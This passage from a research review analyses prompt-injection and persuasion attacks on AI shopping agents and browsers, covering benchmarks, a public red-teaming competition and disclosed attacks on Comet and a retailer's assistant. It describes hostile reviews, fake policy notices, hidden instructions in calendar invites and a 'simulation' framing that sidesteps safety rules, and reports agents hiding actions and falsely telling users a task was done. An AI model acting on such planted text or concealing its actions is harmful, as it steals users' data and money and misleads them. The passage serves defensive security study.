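Wang and colleagues took one of the attacks that promote a product and varied how closely the attacker's goal matched the user's request. If the user wants a kettle, the review in the closest match promotes a different kettle. In a looser match, it promotes something from another category, such as a desk lamp. In the third version, the attacker wants something other than a purchase.

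| Attacker's goal | BrowserUse | NanoBrowser |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a similar product | 70.83% | 79.17% |
| Buy an unrelated product | 30.56% | 27.78% |
| Do something other than buy | 5.56% | 27.78% |

This is bad for shoppers because the attacker with the most obvious motive is a rival seller who wants them to buy its kettle instead.

When the attacker's goal was something other than a purchase, the attack often disrupted the user's task without achieving that goal. NanoBrowser's task deviation was 48.61% in this case, compared with 8.33% when the attacker's goal closely matched the user's task.

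The user's wording also affected how often attacks succeeded. In a test of one product-switching attack, which used a hostile review, the success rate was 77.78% when the user both authorised the agent to pay with the account's default details and described a time-sensitive situation. It fell to 65.97% without the authorisation and to 61.11% without the time pressure.

**Point of exposure.** An agent that gets lost on the way to the product page never reads the hostile review, and the run then counts as a failed attack. To see how much this matters, the researchers started BrowserUse at different points in the same task. Attacks succeeded in 70.8% of runs that began on the shop's homepage and in 97.2% of runs that began at the injected text. The overall rate is roughly a product of two probabilities:

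$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{agent reaches the text}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{agent reaches the text})$$

If the second factor is 0.972 in both versions, the agent reached the text in about 73% of the full runs. Wang and colleagues infer that their rates should be read as a lower bound for more capable agents, which will get lost less often. This follows only if more capable agents remain equally easy to fool. A better model might also be better at recognising that it should not follow instructions in a review.

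**Contradictory ratings.** In another comparison, a review was written to make the agent cancel a purchase, and the researchers changed only the star rating beside it. GPT-5 cancelled in 55.56% of runs when the rating matched the review's negative tone, and in 19.44% when it contradicted the text. Gemini cancelled in 86.11% of runs either way. GPT-5 seems to have treated the mismatch as a warning sign, but a real attacker also chooses the rating and can make it match the text.

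**Altered product images.** In the last comparison, GPT-5 agents on BrowserUse chose among three packs of Diet Pepsi, with 30 runs per condition. With the original photos, they chose the 15-pack in three runs. After the researchers added fake bestseller badges and similar cues to its photo, without changing the page's text, the agents chose it in 23 runs.

Giving the 15-pack a low rating reduced this from 23 runs to seven. Wang and colleagues say the rating weakened the effect without removing it, but the difference between seven runs and the three with the original photo could easily be chance. They don't report results for the low rating with the original photo, which would be the right comparison. The jump from three to 23 is much harder to dismiss, although it comes from one brand and one way of editing a picture.

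### How much weight StakeBench can bear

GPT-5 scored all of the runs, including its own. This could have biased the results, so people checked half of the attacked runs without knowing which agent or model had produced them. They agreed with GPT-5 on 90.66% of the attack success labels and 89.74% of the task deviation labels. Disagreement on about one label in eleven probably can't explain the gap between 41.67% and 68.59%, but it does make the ordering of 52.99% and 53.85% meaningless.

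Three repeats per case are enough to compare the four combinations, but Wang and colleagues say they are too few to calculate confidence intervals for individual templates.

The test setup is a bigger limitation. Both models date from 2025, and the researchers ran two open-source agents in their default form, without testing any defences. The simulated user also takes no further part after delegating the task, whereas Muse and ChatGPT Wallet ask the user for approval before each purchase. A user asked for approval might well have noticed a changed delivery address or a third identical order.

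StakeBench is good evidence that an ordinary reviewer can redirect a capable agent that has no special protection, but weak evidence of how often such an attack would succeed against any product on sale in late 2026.

### Persuasion spread over several pages

Most StakeBench attacks rely on a single hostile review. In *AgentLAB*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how repeated exposure to slanted text affects an agent as it browses. They used WebShop, an older simulated shop, and gave the agent a standing instruction to prefer cheaper products that met the user's requirements. They then added text promoting other aims, such as quality or a particular brand, to search results and product descriptions. They call the resulting change in behaviour "objective drifting".

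In one example, the user wanted a quick-drying men's T-shirt in a given size and colour for less than $70. In the clean shop, the agent bought one for $13.71, the lowest price it had seen. In the altered shop, it saw the same prices but bought a "Pro" version for $49.99. Like the $58 kettle, that shirt was still under the user's limit.

How often this worked depended heavily on the model.

| Model | Attack success rate |
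|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 73.7% |
| Llama-3.1 | 67.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.3% |

GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are both commercial models from late 2025, so a model's age and general ability don't explain the spread. These results are also evidence against treating StakeBench's rates as a lower bound for stronger agents.

The attacker here was more powerful than a typical seller. A second language model wrote the slanted text and revised it in response to what the agent did. A real seller could learn something from sales figures, but couldn't watch an individual shopper's agent and rewrite the listing while the agent browsed.

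It's also hard to say how much of the effect came from persuasion. Jiang and colleagues describe the added text as subtle and its individual pieces as harmless-looking, but their strategies include posing as the user to announce a change of preference and citing an invented purchasing policy. Another strategy is to openly tell the agent to stop economising, which is plain prompt injection.

The results with simple defences support the same conclusion. Repeating the user's request at every round cut GPT-5.1's rate from 73.7% to 31.0%, and a classifier trained to spot malicious instructions cut it to 7.8%. The classifier's success suggests that much of the text read like instructions, because it shouldn't detect much in a listing that only praises a shirt's stitching.

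### Choices without an attacker

Shopping agents favour some products over others even when nobody is trying to mislead them. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues studied this with a mock shop that shows eight products in two rows of four. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines. They ran 500 scenarios for each kind, shuffling the products' positions and randomly varying their prices, ratings, review counts and labels.

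They then fitted a standard model of choice. Each product $j$ in scenario $i$ gets a score $U_{ij}$ that adds up the effects of its position, labels, price and other features, and the agent picks it with probability

$$P(j \text{ chosen in } i) = \frac{e^{U_{ij}}}{\sum_{k=1}^{8} e^{U_{ik}}}$$

For GPT-4.1, the top row adds 1.045 to a product's score, and the leftmost column adds 1.122 compared with the rightmost. If all eight products were identical, GPT-4.1 would therefore pick the top-left one about 37% of the time and the bottom-right one about 4%. An unbiased agent would pick each 12.5% of the time. The other two models also chose products in the top row more often, but Claude Sonnet 4 chose more from the middle columns and Gemini more from the right.

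Telling the agents to ignore position didn't significantly reduce their position bias. The bias also persisted when the agents received a plain ranked list of product data instead of a web page, so agents that use a shop's software interface may have the same problem.

The agents also made simple mistakes. When one product was slightly cheaper than otherwise identical ones, GPT-4.1 failed to pick it about 9% of the time. When one had a rating 0.1 stars higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to pick it in 28.7% of trials.

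An attacker can't normally choose a product's position, but may be able to imitate a label. All three models avoided products marked "Sponsored" and favoured those marked "Overall Pick", a label that the shop awards. The Diet Pepsi result suggests that a seller may get some of that label's benefit by drawing a badge on the product photo, if the agent can't tell the shop's badges from the seller's.

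Allouah and colleagues also had an AI system rewrite one product's description, using information about how competing products were selling. A single rewrite raised the product's market share by 2.5 to 6 percentage points on average, depending on the shopping model, and the gain was statistically significant in a quarter of the experiments. The effect is much weaker than those in StakeBench, and rewriting a description is ordinary marketing as long as the description is true. Sellers would still find it appealing, because it breaks no rules and applies to every agent that reads the page.

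People also respond to wording and position, but the MIT Media Lab found in its ABxLab project that agents were far more susceptible than people to changes in order, price, rating and short persuasive texts. The texts shifted agents' choices even between otherwise identical products.

### Commands compared with false claims

A dishonest seller can either give a shopping agent an instruction to buy a kettle or make false claims about the kettle. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches in a simulated market built mainly at Microsoft. A customer's AI agent searches for restaurants or building contractors, exchanges messages with the businesses' AI agents, receives offers and pays for one.

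The researchers let businesses put manipulative text in their own descriptions. Some versions contained only false claims, such as invented awards, fake reviews or warnings about food poisoning at rival restaurants. A basic injection instructed customers' agents to choose the business. A stronger one was written as an emergency notice that accused named competitors of serious offences and told agents not to contact them.

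The injections often redirected every payment made by GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and the small Qwen3-4B to the manipulative business. False claims also increased payments to that business, especially when the two smaller models were shown claims about awards and popularity. Claude Sonnet 4.5 barely responded to any of the tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them, although the strong injection had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market.

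For the weaker models, then, commands were more effective than claims. This comparison is imperfect because the strong injection also contained many false claims, so the basic injection is a better test of a command alone.

StakeBench reports different results for product choice. One of its two indirect templates for promoting another product used fake authority, and the other used false comparisons that made the attacker's product look superior. The first succeeded in 77.8% of runs and the second in 76.4%, averaged over the four combinations of agent and model. When a user has asked the agent to take advice from reviews, a false comparison seems to work about as well as an impersonated authority. This fits the earlier finding by Buecheler and colleagues that adding one sentence without a command could make a model accept a higher price.

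Lies can do fewer kinds of harm, however. A false claim about noise can persuade an agent to buy a kettle, but it gives the agent no reason to publish the customer's address. For that, an attacker has to get the agent to take on a new task, which GPT-5 almost always refused to do in StakeBench. The same model bought the attacker's product in 90% of runs. Making models better at refusing instructions from strangers could therefore stop most of the leaks without stopping agents from buying the attacker's products.

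*AI Shoppers Bought An Obviously Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026), from Slobodan Manic's column and blog No Hacks, reports the most recent test of a false offer. Nine models made 6,156 Christmas shopping runs and bought the fake deal in 37% of them. Only Claude Opus never bought it. If each model made the same number of runs, the other eight bought it in about 42% of theirs.

This number isn't directly comparable to StakeBench's, which measures something different. How appealing a fake deal is depends on the size of the discount and on what else is for sale, and "obviously" is Manic's own description. The result is still useful because it is recent and suggests that many models will act on an offer that a person would find suspicious.

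Claude models did well in all three experiments designed to mislead them, with Sonnet 4.5 tested in Magentic Marketplace and AgentLAB and Opus in the No Hacks runs. So resistance to commands and resistance to false claims may go together, at least in one company's models. But Sonnet 4.5 still shopped poorly in some of the Magentic Marketplace tests, where both it and GPT-4o accepted the first offer they received every time. Across all the models, agents chose the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and rarely chose the third. A business could exploit this by replying quickly, without writing anything misleading.

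When Bansal and colleagues gave agents 100 search results instead of three, the benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that their market's design partly caused the drop, because contacting more unsuitable businesses makes a poor early offer more likely.

### From simulated shops to real purchases

For a real shopper, the chance that hostile text causes a bad purchase is roughly a product of four probabilities, each conditional on the ones before it:

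$$P(\text{text is present}) \times P(\text{agent reads it}) \times P(\text{agent acts on it}) \times P(\text{order goes through})$$

StakeBench sets the first term to 1, because the researchers plant the text on the agent's route. The last term is also close to 1, because nobody reviews the order. The 42% to 69% range therefore estimates the two middle terms together, and does not measure how many real product pages carry such text. A real marketplace can also delete a hostile review or bury it under thousands of others, which StakeBench's simulated shop does not do.

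Agents may currently be less likely to encounter hostile text in real shops than in simulated ones, because real shopping is harder. An agent that can't find a suitable television, as often happened in Visa's autumn test, may never reach the poisoned review. Gemini and Muse scored highest in that test (Roberts, 2026, *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops*). By the reasoning behind StakeBench's exposure experiment, the better agents would also encounter more hostile text.

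The design of a simulation can change how an agent shops even before an attack begins. Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University tested eight models in a simulated shop and found that they were less likely to find the lowest unit price when they had vague instructions and had to pay an artificial cost to inspect product details (Nordqvist, 2026, *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly*). The eight-product shop in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* has no detail pages and shows everything relevant on one screen. An agent there can't skip product details to save effort, or leave the shop to read a stranger's buying guide, as the kettle agent did.

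Results also go out of date quickly. When Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, Allouah and colleagues found that the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top. A percentage measured on one version may be wrong for the next, even under the same product name. Simulated markets also tend not to change over time. In Magentic Marketplace, neither the agents nor the businesses learned from earlier sales, whereas real sellers would copy whatever worked and real shops would respond.

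Simulated shops are much better at showing cause and effect. If only the photo of a 15-pack changes and agents start buying it, the photo is almost certainly the reason. Real sales data could not show this as clearly. Some of these causal findings should generalise better than others. An attack promoting a similar product beat one promoting an unrelated product by at least 40 points on both of StakeBench's agents, so the same ordering seems likely on a commercial agent. The contradictory rating protected GPT-5 but did nothing for Gemini, so a shop that relied on it would have to test it on each model.

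## Tests and demonstrations on released agents

StakeBench tested two open-source agents in a fictional shop. The evidence on models and products that companies have released to the public comes from a competition in which hundreds of people attacked 13 models, and from demonstrations in which researchers got one product to do something harmful. The competition's organisers counted every attempt but tested the models without the filters that some vendors add. The demonstrations used real products, but the researchers rarely reported how many attempts they needed.

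### The public competition

Gray Swan AI, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, ran the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena over three weeks with $40,000 in prizes. The UK's AI Security Institute and several AI companies sponsored it. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people attempted about 272,000 attacks, of which 8,648 succeeded. The targeted models came from nine companies and included Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.

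The competition had 41 scenarios. In 18, the agent called software tools, as a shopping agent does when it uses a shop's interface. In eight, it worked from screenshots with a mouse and keyboard, like a browser agent, and in the other 15 it wrote code. Each scenario started partway through a conversation in which a user had asked for something harmless. The attacker could fill in one piece of text, such as the body of an email or the comment field of a review, and was given a fixed goal that the user clearly wouldn't want.

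The attacker's goal is closely related to the agent's current task. In one scenario, the user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker, who controls a marketing email in the same inbox, tries to get the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

Dziemian and colleagues also required the attack to stay hidden from the user, because people tend to read only an agent's final reply. Many products show a log of the agent's steps, but it is usually too long and complicated to inspect properly.

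Two judges decide whether an attack succeeded. A program compares the agent's actions with the attacker's goal, for instance by matching the tool it called and the details it entered. A language model reads the agent's final reply and scores it from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, with a pass mark of 7 on each. Concealment is always one of the criteria, and some scenarios also require the agent to give the user a false explanation. Seven scenarios use only the program, which does not check concealment.

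### The shopping scenarios

In the shopping-assistant scenario, a user asks the assistant to post a five-star review of a product. The assistant first reads the existing reviews, one of which the attacker wrote. In the published example, the attacker disguised this review as a change in the platform's policy. The assistant posted a one-star review and told the user that it had posted the five-star review.

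This attack uses the false authority pattern from Louck's fake marketplace policy, but the victim is a seller, who gets a bad rating from a satisfied customer. The user loses no money and would have to return to the product page to discover the rating.

Another scenario is closer to the kettle purchase. A user asks an agent to buy a single pack of a particular coffee, and the attacker controls a note on the product page. In the published example, the note falsely claimed that the page's size options were mislabelled, to make the agent pick a three-pack. The agent bought the single pack anyway, so the attack failed the program's check. It passed the language model's check because the agent's reply didn't reveal the attack.

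Dziemian and colleagues report success rates by model and by type of agent but not by scenario, so they give no rate for shopping alone. That rate can't be estimated from these two examples.

### Success rates by model

The attack success rate here is

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{\text{submissions that passed every judge}}{\text{all attempts}}$$

Participants could revise and retry an attack after reading the agent's reply, and they asked for a verdict only when the attack looked promising. They made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634 of them for judging. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts, including unsubmitted drafts, and 12.8% of submissions.

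Every model failed some of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest failure rate, at 0.5%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 1.3%. Kimi K2's rate was 4.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was the highest, at 8.5%. Participants succeeded against Gemini in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, and against Opus in 13 of them.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposed the competition and commented on its design. Its involvement is less worrying because participants did not know which model they were attacking. The website gave the models random names, different for each participant.

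The two settings that resemble shopping gave these rates:

| Setting | All models | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling tools | 4.82% | 8.9% | 0.6% |
| Using a screen, mouse and keyboard | 3.13% | 16.2% | 1.1% |

Overall, attacks worked more often on tool-calling agents than on browser agents, but the reverse was true for Gemini and Opus. The table therefore doesn't settle whether a browser agent is riskier than one that uses a shop's interface.

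General ability was a poor predictor of resistance to prompt injection. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, but Gemini's attack success rate was nearly twice Kimi's. Across the models, the correlation between science score and attack success rate was weak ($r = -0.31$) and could easily be due to chance. This is more evidence against treating StakeBench's rates as a lower bound for more capable agents.

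The published rates count an attack as successful only if the agent also conceals it, so they understate how often agents carry out the harmful action. Gemini did so in about 16% of attempts, and a language model judged that about 53% of those also met the concealment requirement, which gives the 8.5% rate. For Opus, only 23.7% of harmful actions met that requirement, so the action must have happened in roughly 2% of attempts, about four times the published rate. An honest reply helps with some harms more than others. If the agent admits ordering the wrong kettle, the user can cancel the order, but if it admits posting the user's address, other people may already have seen it.

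These percentages are much lower than StakeBench's, but StakeBench repeated a few selected attacks, while the competition counted every attempt, including beginners' failed drafts. The competition also used only goals that were plainly against the user's wishes, and GPT-5 rarely carried those out. Some of StakeBench's users had allowed the agent to buy a different product.

### Reusing attacks that worked

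A real attacker could sign up for the same agent as their victims, practise on their own account, and post only the text that worked. For that attacker, the important number is how often a successful attack works again.

Dziemian and colleagues collected 2,679 successful attacks and ran them against all of the models. When they reran attacks on the Claude and GPT models where those attacks had first succeeded, at least half worked again. So an attack that has worked once on a model can be fairly reliable against it, even if only 0.5% of all attempts on that model succeed.

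Attacks also transferred between models, mostly from more resistant models to weaker ones. The 44 collected attacks that beat Opus, the most resistant model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. A seller who wants to influence every shopping agent that reads a listing would therefore do best to develop attacks against the most resistant one.

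Some attacks needed very little adapting. One family of 63 nearly identical attacks, all written by a single participant, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. They presented the conversation as a simulation so that the agent would act as if the normal safety rules didn't apply.

The newer Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the original competition, was vulnerable to 16% of the collected attacks, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is a big improvement, although none of the attacks were written for the newer model.

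### How far the competition's rates apply to products

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is to a single injected message. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing their attack, and they knew exactly which action to aim for. An attacker who hides instructions in a kettle review doesn't know what a given shopper has asked for or which tools the shopper's agent has. The organisers also asked vendors to switch off any filters that normally screen the model's input and output, so a finished product may block attacks that worked on the model alone.

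But other features of the competition lower the rates. The rates average over participants with very different skills, and about 50 of them produced roughly 88% of the activity. Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants had not run out of successful attacks when the competition ended. Participants also had only one message per conversation, while a shopping agent may read several reviews by the same attacker. Calling the rates an "upper bound" therefore seems too strong, even for the models tested.

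Most of the models also ran with their step-by-step reasoning turned off. In the reruns, 30% of attacks succeeded against Kimi K2 with reasoning on and 35% with it off. This is only one comparison on one model, but if other models behave similarly, products that reason before they act should resist attacks slightly better than the competition results suggest.

The ranking of models is more reliable than the rates. Each model faced a similar number of attackers, and the order stayed largely stable throughout the competition. The Claude models performed best in the reruns too, which is consistent with their results in simulated shops.

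### Guardio's fake shop

Most demonstrations on released products have involved AI browsers, particularly Comet, from the AI search company Perplexity. Guardio, which sells protection against online scams, published one of the first on August 20, 2025, according to Windows Central's *A perfect trust chain gone rogue*.

For *Scamlexity*, Guardio's researchers used an AI site builder to make a fake Walmart shop. They opened it in Comet and asked the agent to buy an Apple Watch. The agent put one in the cart, filled in the address and card details saved in the browser, and placed the order without asking for confirmation. Google's blocklist of dangerous sites was active in Comet but didn't flag the page.

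Guardio describes no injected text on the site, though people often cite this purchase as an example of prompt injection. The agent was following its user's instruction and was deceived about who ran the shop, as a careless person might be. The researchers had opened the fake shop themselves, so the test doesn't show whether the agent would have chosen it over the real Walmart.

Guardio ran the test "multiple times" but doesn't say how many. Sometimes Comet refused, sometimes it left the checkout to the user, and sometimes it completed the purchase. In *AI browsers fall for scams and phishing, security researchers say*, iTnews describes its own attempt to buy things with Comet, which filled a cart but wouldn't enter payment details or personal information. iTnews asked Perplexity for comment but reported no reply.

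Guardio tested prompt injection separately, on a page with a fake captcha, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. Comet would normally leave a captcha to the user. Text invisible to people led the agent to treat this one as a special version that AI agents were allowed to solve. The agent clicked the button, which downloaded a harmless file. A real attacker could have used malware. Guardio doesn't report how many times it ran this test either.

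Guardio reports no fix for either test, so it is unclear whether the attacks still work. Guardio's *AgenticBlabbering* describes a later experiment with a fake pet shop, in which Comet rejected the first three versions of the scam but gave its user's login details to the fourth, a better fake. Comet could evidently detect crude fakes by then, and may have been able to all along.

### Brave's Reddit comment

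Brave published its own report on Comet the same day. Brave makes a competing browser and was building a similar agent, so it had an interest in finding the problem and explaining how to solve it. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Kaul Sahib, describes a user who clicks a button to summarise a Reddit discussion in which one comment contains hidden instructions.

Comet passed the page to its model without separating the user's request from the page's text, and the agent treated the comment as part of the user's instructions. It looked up the email address on the user's Perplexity account, requested a one-time login code, read the code in the user's Gmail, and posted both as a reply to the comment. Anyone who read the reply in time could have taken over the account.

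The user only asked for a summary and no shopping took place, but an attacker could use a review section just as well as a Reddit thread. The attack follows the same pattern as Villa and Tan's example of a shopping agent that posts card details under a review.

Chaikin and Kaul Sahib show the attack working once and give no success rate. They reported the flaw to Perplexity on July 25, and Perplexity released a first fix two days later. The next day they found that the fix was incomplete. On August 13 the flaw appeared to be fixed, so they published a week later. Further tests then showed that Perplexity still hadn't fully dealt with this kind of attack, and they reported it again.

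Perplexity says the flaw "is fixed", according to a statement in PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*. Both sides could be right if Perplexity blocked the exact attack that Brave demonstrated but not close variations of it.

Perplexity had good reason to expect attacks like this. Before launching Comet, it hired the security firm Trail of Bits to test the browser. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes four injection techniques that could extract a user's private information from Gmail. Despite this testing, outsiders found more examples and reported them within weeks of one another.

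In October 2025 Amazon sent Perplexity a cease-and-desist letter that cited press coverage of the August reports by Brave and Guardio (Amazon, 2025). The letter is evidence that the demonstrations attracted attention, but it contains no new test of Comet.

Kaul Sahib writes in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that Brave later disclosed several more flaws of this type, and that OpenAI adopted some of Brave's recommendations in its ChatGPT Atlas browser.

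### PleaseFix

Zenity, which sells security software for AI agents, announced a family of attacks called PleaseFix on March 3, 2026. The best documented again target Comet. In *PerplexedBrowser*, an attacker sent the user a calendar invitation containing instructions, and the user asked Comet to accept the meeting. The agent treated the instructions as steps in handling the invitation. It browsed the folders on the user's computer, opened sensitive files and sent their contents to the attacker, all in under a minute.

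Comet produced internal safety warnings during the attack, but the data had left the computer by the time it reacted. A shopping agent with the same weakness might detect a suspicious review only after placing the order.

A second attack targeted stored passwords. According to Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* report on the password manager 1Password, the agent could open the user's vault on the web, reveal the passwords and send them out through ordinary web requests.

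Zenity (2026) calls these attacks "zero-click", which is slightly misleading because the user has to ask the agent to deal with the invitation. But that is a normal request, and the user has no reason to think it dangerous. Like the earlier demonstrations, Zenity's show that the attacks worked, but not how often.

Zenity reported the file theft on October 22, 2025, and Perplexity issued a fix about three months later, on January 23, 2026, according to the timeline that Khushal reposted on a security forum in *PerplexedBrowser*. The researchers got around that fix, and a second followed on February 13, according to *A calendar invite was all it took* (2026). Zenity lists the file theft as fixed before publication.

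The password attack is less fully resolved. 1Password attributed the root cause to Perplexity's browser. Both companies released protections, but The Decoder reported in March 2026 that users had to switch some of them on, which left the default settings vulnerable.

A fix of this kind may not make the agent any better at recognising injected instructions. Comet could read local files without the user's explicit approval, and blocking that access prevents the theft even if the agent still tries to follow the instructions in the invitation. An attacker might still get the agent to misuse its remaining access. A shopping agent needs access to the basket and checkout to make purchases, so its developer can't simply remove that access.

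Zenity has since extended the work to other products, and an undated page on its findings lists complete attacks on five AI browsers, including Comet, Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome and ChatGPT Atlas. The problem therefore isn't limited to Perplexity. Comet appears often in these reports, but it was available early, and Guardio picked it because it was the only public browser at the time that could act on its own.

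### A retailer's own assistant

Retailers' own assistants can be vulnerable too. In March 2026, researchers at Rein Security attacked the shopping assistant of a major retailer, whose name they have withheld for legal reasons. SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* describes how they went from a product comparison to running their own code on the system behind the assistant.

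The researchers began with prompt injection. The assistant could fetch material from outside websites when it compared products, so they got it to read a page they controlled. It then acted on their text as though it belonged to the comparison. Through later requests, they also got the assistant to disclose some of its internal instructions and the tools it could use.

The rest of the chain depended on more familiar mistakes. The retailer screened messages in the chat window to keep conversations on shopping, but applied weaker checks to the search box, which led to the same assistant. The system behind the assistant ran code that the researchers supplied, which it should not do whatever the model outputs. The app also exposed Google Maps keys in its network traffic, where anyone inspecting it could have found them without using the assistant.

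The retailer can use standard methods to apply the same checks to every input, isolate the system that runs code and replace the exposed keys. These repairs would prevent a takeover of the assistant's server and leave only the much smaller problem that is specific to language models, which is that outside text can still influence a product comparison.

The people at risk also differ from those in the kettle example. The researchers used their own copy of the app and reached no other customer's data, so the main victim in their demonstration was the retailer. They did not show that a seller or reviewer could use the assistant against another shopper. An attacker who could run code on the server might well be able to, but that would take a further step.

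Rein reported the flaws on March 13, and they were still open when it published its findings on July 16. Outsiders do not know which retailer it was, so they cannot repeat the test or check whether the retailer has since fixed the flaws. Rein also argues that companies need to monitor what happens inside an agent instead of only filtering its inputs and outputs. The uneven filtering in this case only partly supports that advice, because a filter that the retailer forgot to apply is little evidence of how well filters work.

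### What one success proves

A single successful attack proves that the attack was possible on that version of the product with those settings. If a company has promised that its agent will never send a user's files to a stranger, one such case breaks the promise. A successful attack on a real product also shows that the vendor's filters, which the competition could not test, were not enough to stop the attack.

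It doesn't show how often the attack works. If each run succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ runs is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

Even if Comet bought from the fake Walmart only 5% of the time, Guardio would have had a 40% chance of seeing at least one purchase in ten runs and a 92% chance in 50. Researchers publish the run that worked, so without a count of attempts and successes, a reader can't distinguish an attack that nearly always works from one that rarely does.

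A single failed test likewise does not show that an agent will always stop. If Comet completed 30% of purchases, someone who tried it once would have a 70% chance of seeing it stop. The refusal that iTnews saw is therefore compatible with Guardio's result, even ignoring that they visited different shops.

It takes many runs to show that a fix works. If an attack fails ten times in a row after a patch, its true success rate could still be as high as about 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To lower that limit to 1%, a tester would need about 300 failures in a row. Even then, the result would cover only the attack they repeated. Brave and Zenity both got past a first fix.

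The demonstrations also do not show how many people have been harmed or what criminals have put on live websites, because the researchers attacked their own accounts and devices.

These results become outdated quickly. Perplexity can change Comet overnight without telling its users, and the model inside may change too. The August 2025 reports describe a browser that asked for no confirmation before a purchase, whereas Muse and ChatGPT Wallet now require approval for each purchase. A shopper deciding whether to trust an agent in late 2026 would learn more from a recent test with a stated number of runs than from any of these demonstrations, but the firms that attack finished products have not yet published such a test for shopping.

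## What has been found on the public web

Several teams searched live websites for prompt injections and published their results between March and July 2026. They found thousands of pages with injected text, including some that tried to get an agent to buy something or send money. None of the teams identified a shopper who had lost money this way.

### Google's search of an archived web

In April 2026 Google reported that it had searched for prompt injections in several snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive that captures 2 to 3 billion web pages each month. A program first picked out pages containing phrases common in prompt injections. Google then used its Gemini model to assess the purpose of the suspicious text and whether it fitted the rest of the page, and people reviewed the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, because articles that explain prompt injection quote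 the same phrases that attackers use.

Many of the remaining injections were pranks, such as hidden text that tells an AI assistant to change its tone. Some site owners asked assistants to add useful context to their summaries. Others tried to keep AI systems away, and one sent them to a page that never finishes loading. Businesses planted text telling assistants to recommend them over competitors. A small number of injections were meant to steal data, and several were meant to make an agent delete the user's files.

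Google found little sophistication in these injections. The malicious pages mostly seemed to come from individuals running experiments or playing pranks, and few used the data theft methods that security researchers had published in 2025. The search method probably explains part of this result, because Google looked for well-known phrases and so mostly found attackers who use them. Google accepts that it may have missed unusual ones.

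Google reports that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gives no counts, so this could mean a rise from 100 pages to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. The snapshots also don't contain exactly the same pages, and one operator who adds the same text to a whole site can change the total a lot. The figure is also less useful for shoppers because Google labels only data theft and destruction as malicious, so it apparently leaves out businesses that try to get themselves recommended, as a dishonest kettle seller would.

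The archive also omits most social media, because Common Crawl skips pages behind logins and sites that disallow crawlers. Google plans to study social media separately. The calendar invitation that Zenity used against Comet would not appear in such an archive either.

### How many pages contain injected text

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, provide the counts that Google left out. They searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, or 1.2 billion addresses, for 3,963 phrases. After they removed false matches, 12,075 injections remained, on 9,676 pages:

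$$\frac{9{,}676}{1.2 \times 10^9} \approx \frac{1}{124{,}000}$$

They describe this as a lower bound. Their search could miss text in images, text in other languages and unfamiliar wording. It would also miss a site that shows the injection only to AI agents.

The figure is also too high because a shopping agent would never see much of this text. Site operators wrote roughly 81% of the injections and put more than half of those in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends with a page. Browsers don't display headers, so an agent that works from screenshots or the page's text normally doesn't see them.

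A dishonest seller or reviewer writes on somebody else's site. Khodayari and colleagues found 2,058 pages with injected text from people who supply a site's content, for instance by posting jobs or marketplace listings. Another 127 pages, about one in 9.4 million, had injected text from users such as commenters. The two groups together make up about one page in 549,000. A hostile kettle review would belong to the user group, which is the smallest. These rates may be too low for large marketplaces because the archive underrepresents content that platforms restrict.

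To learn more about why people write these injections, the researchers added examples from two databases of internet-connected servers, which brought the total to 15,387. More than half tried to disrupt whatever AI system read them, typically by getting it to produce nonsense. About 4,100 tried to stop AI systems from reusing a site's content or personal data, and 3,100 tried to expose bots. An injection can have several aims, so these groups overlap. Many site owners were defending themselves against automated copying, so not all of the injections were attacks on users.

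Promotion was less common, with 1,040 injections that praised content or a product and 502 that demanded a positive review. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets or an AI system's private instructions. None of the researchers' categories is for purchases or payments.

Shopping sites had higher rates of injected text than most other kinds of site, even among fairly popular sites, while banking and air travel sites had lower rates. Khodayari and colleagues suggest that money attracts injections. This is plausible, but they don't separate hostile text on shopping sites from text that shops use to keep bots away.

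### Text aimed at purchases and payments

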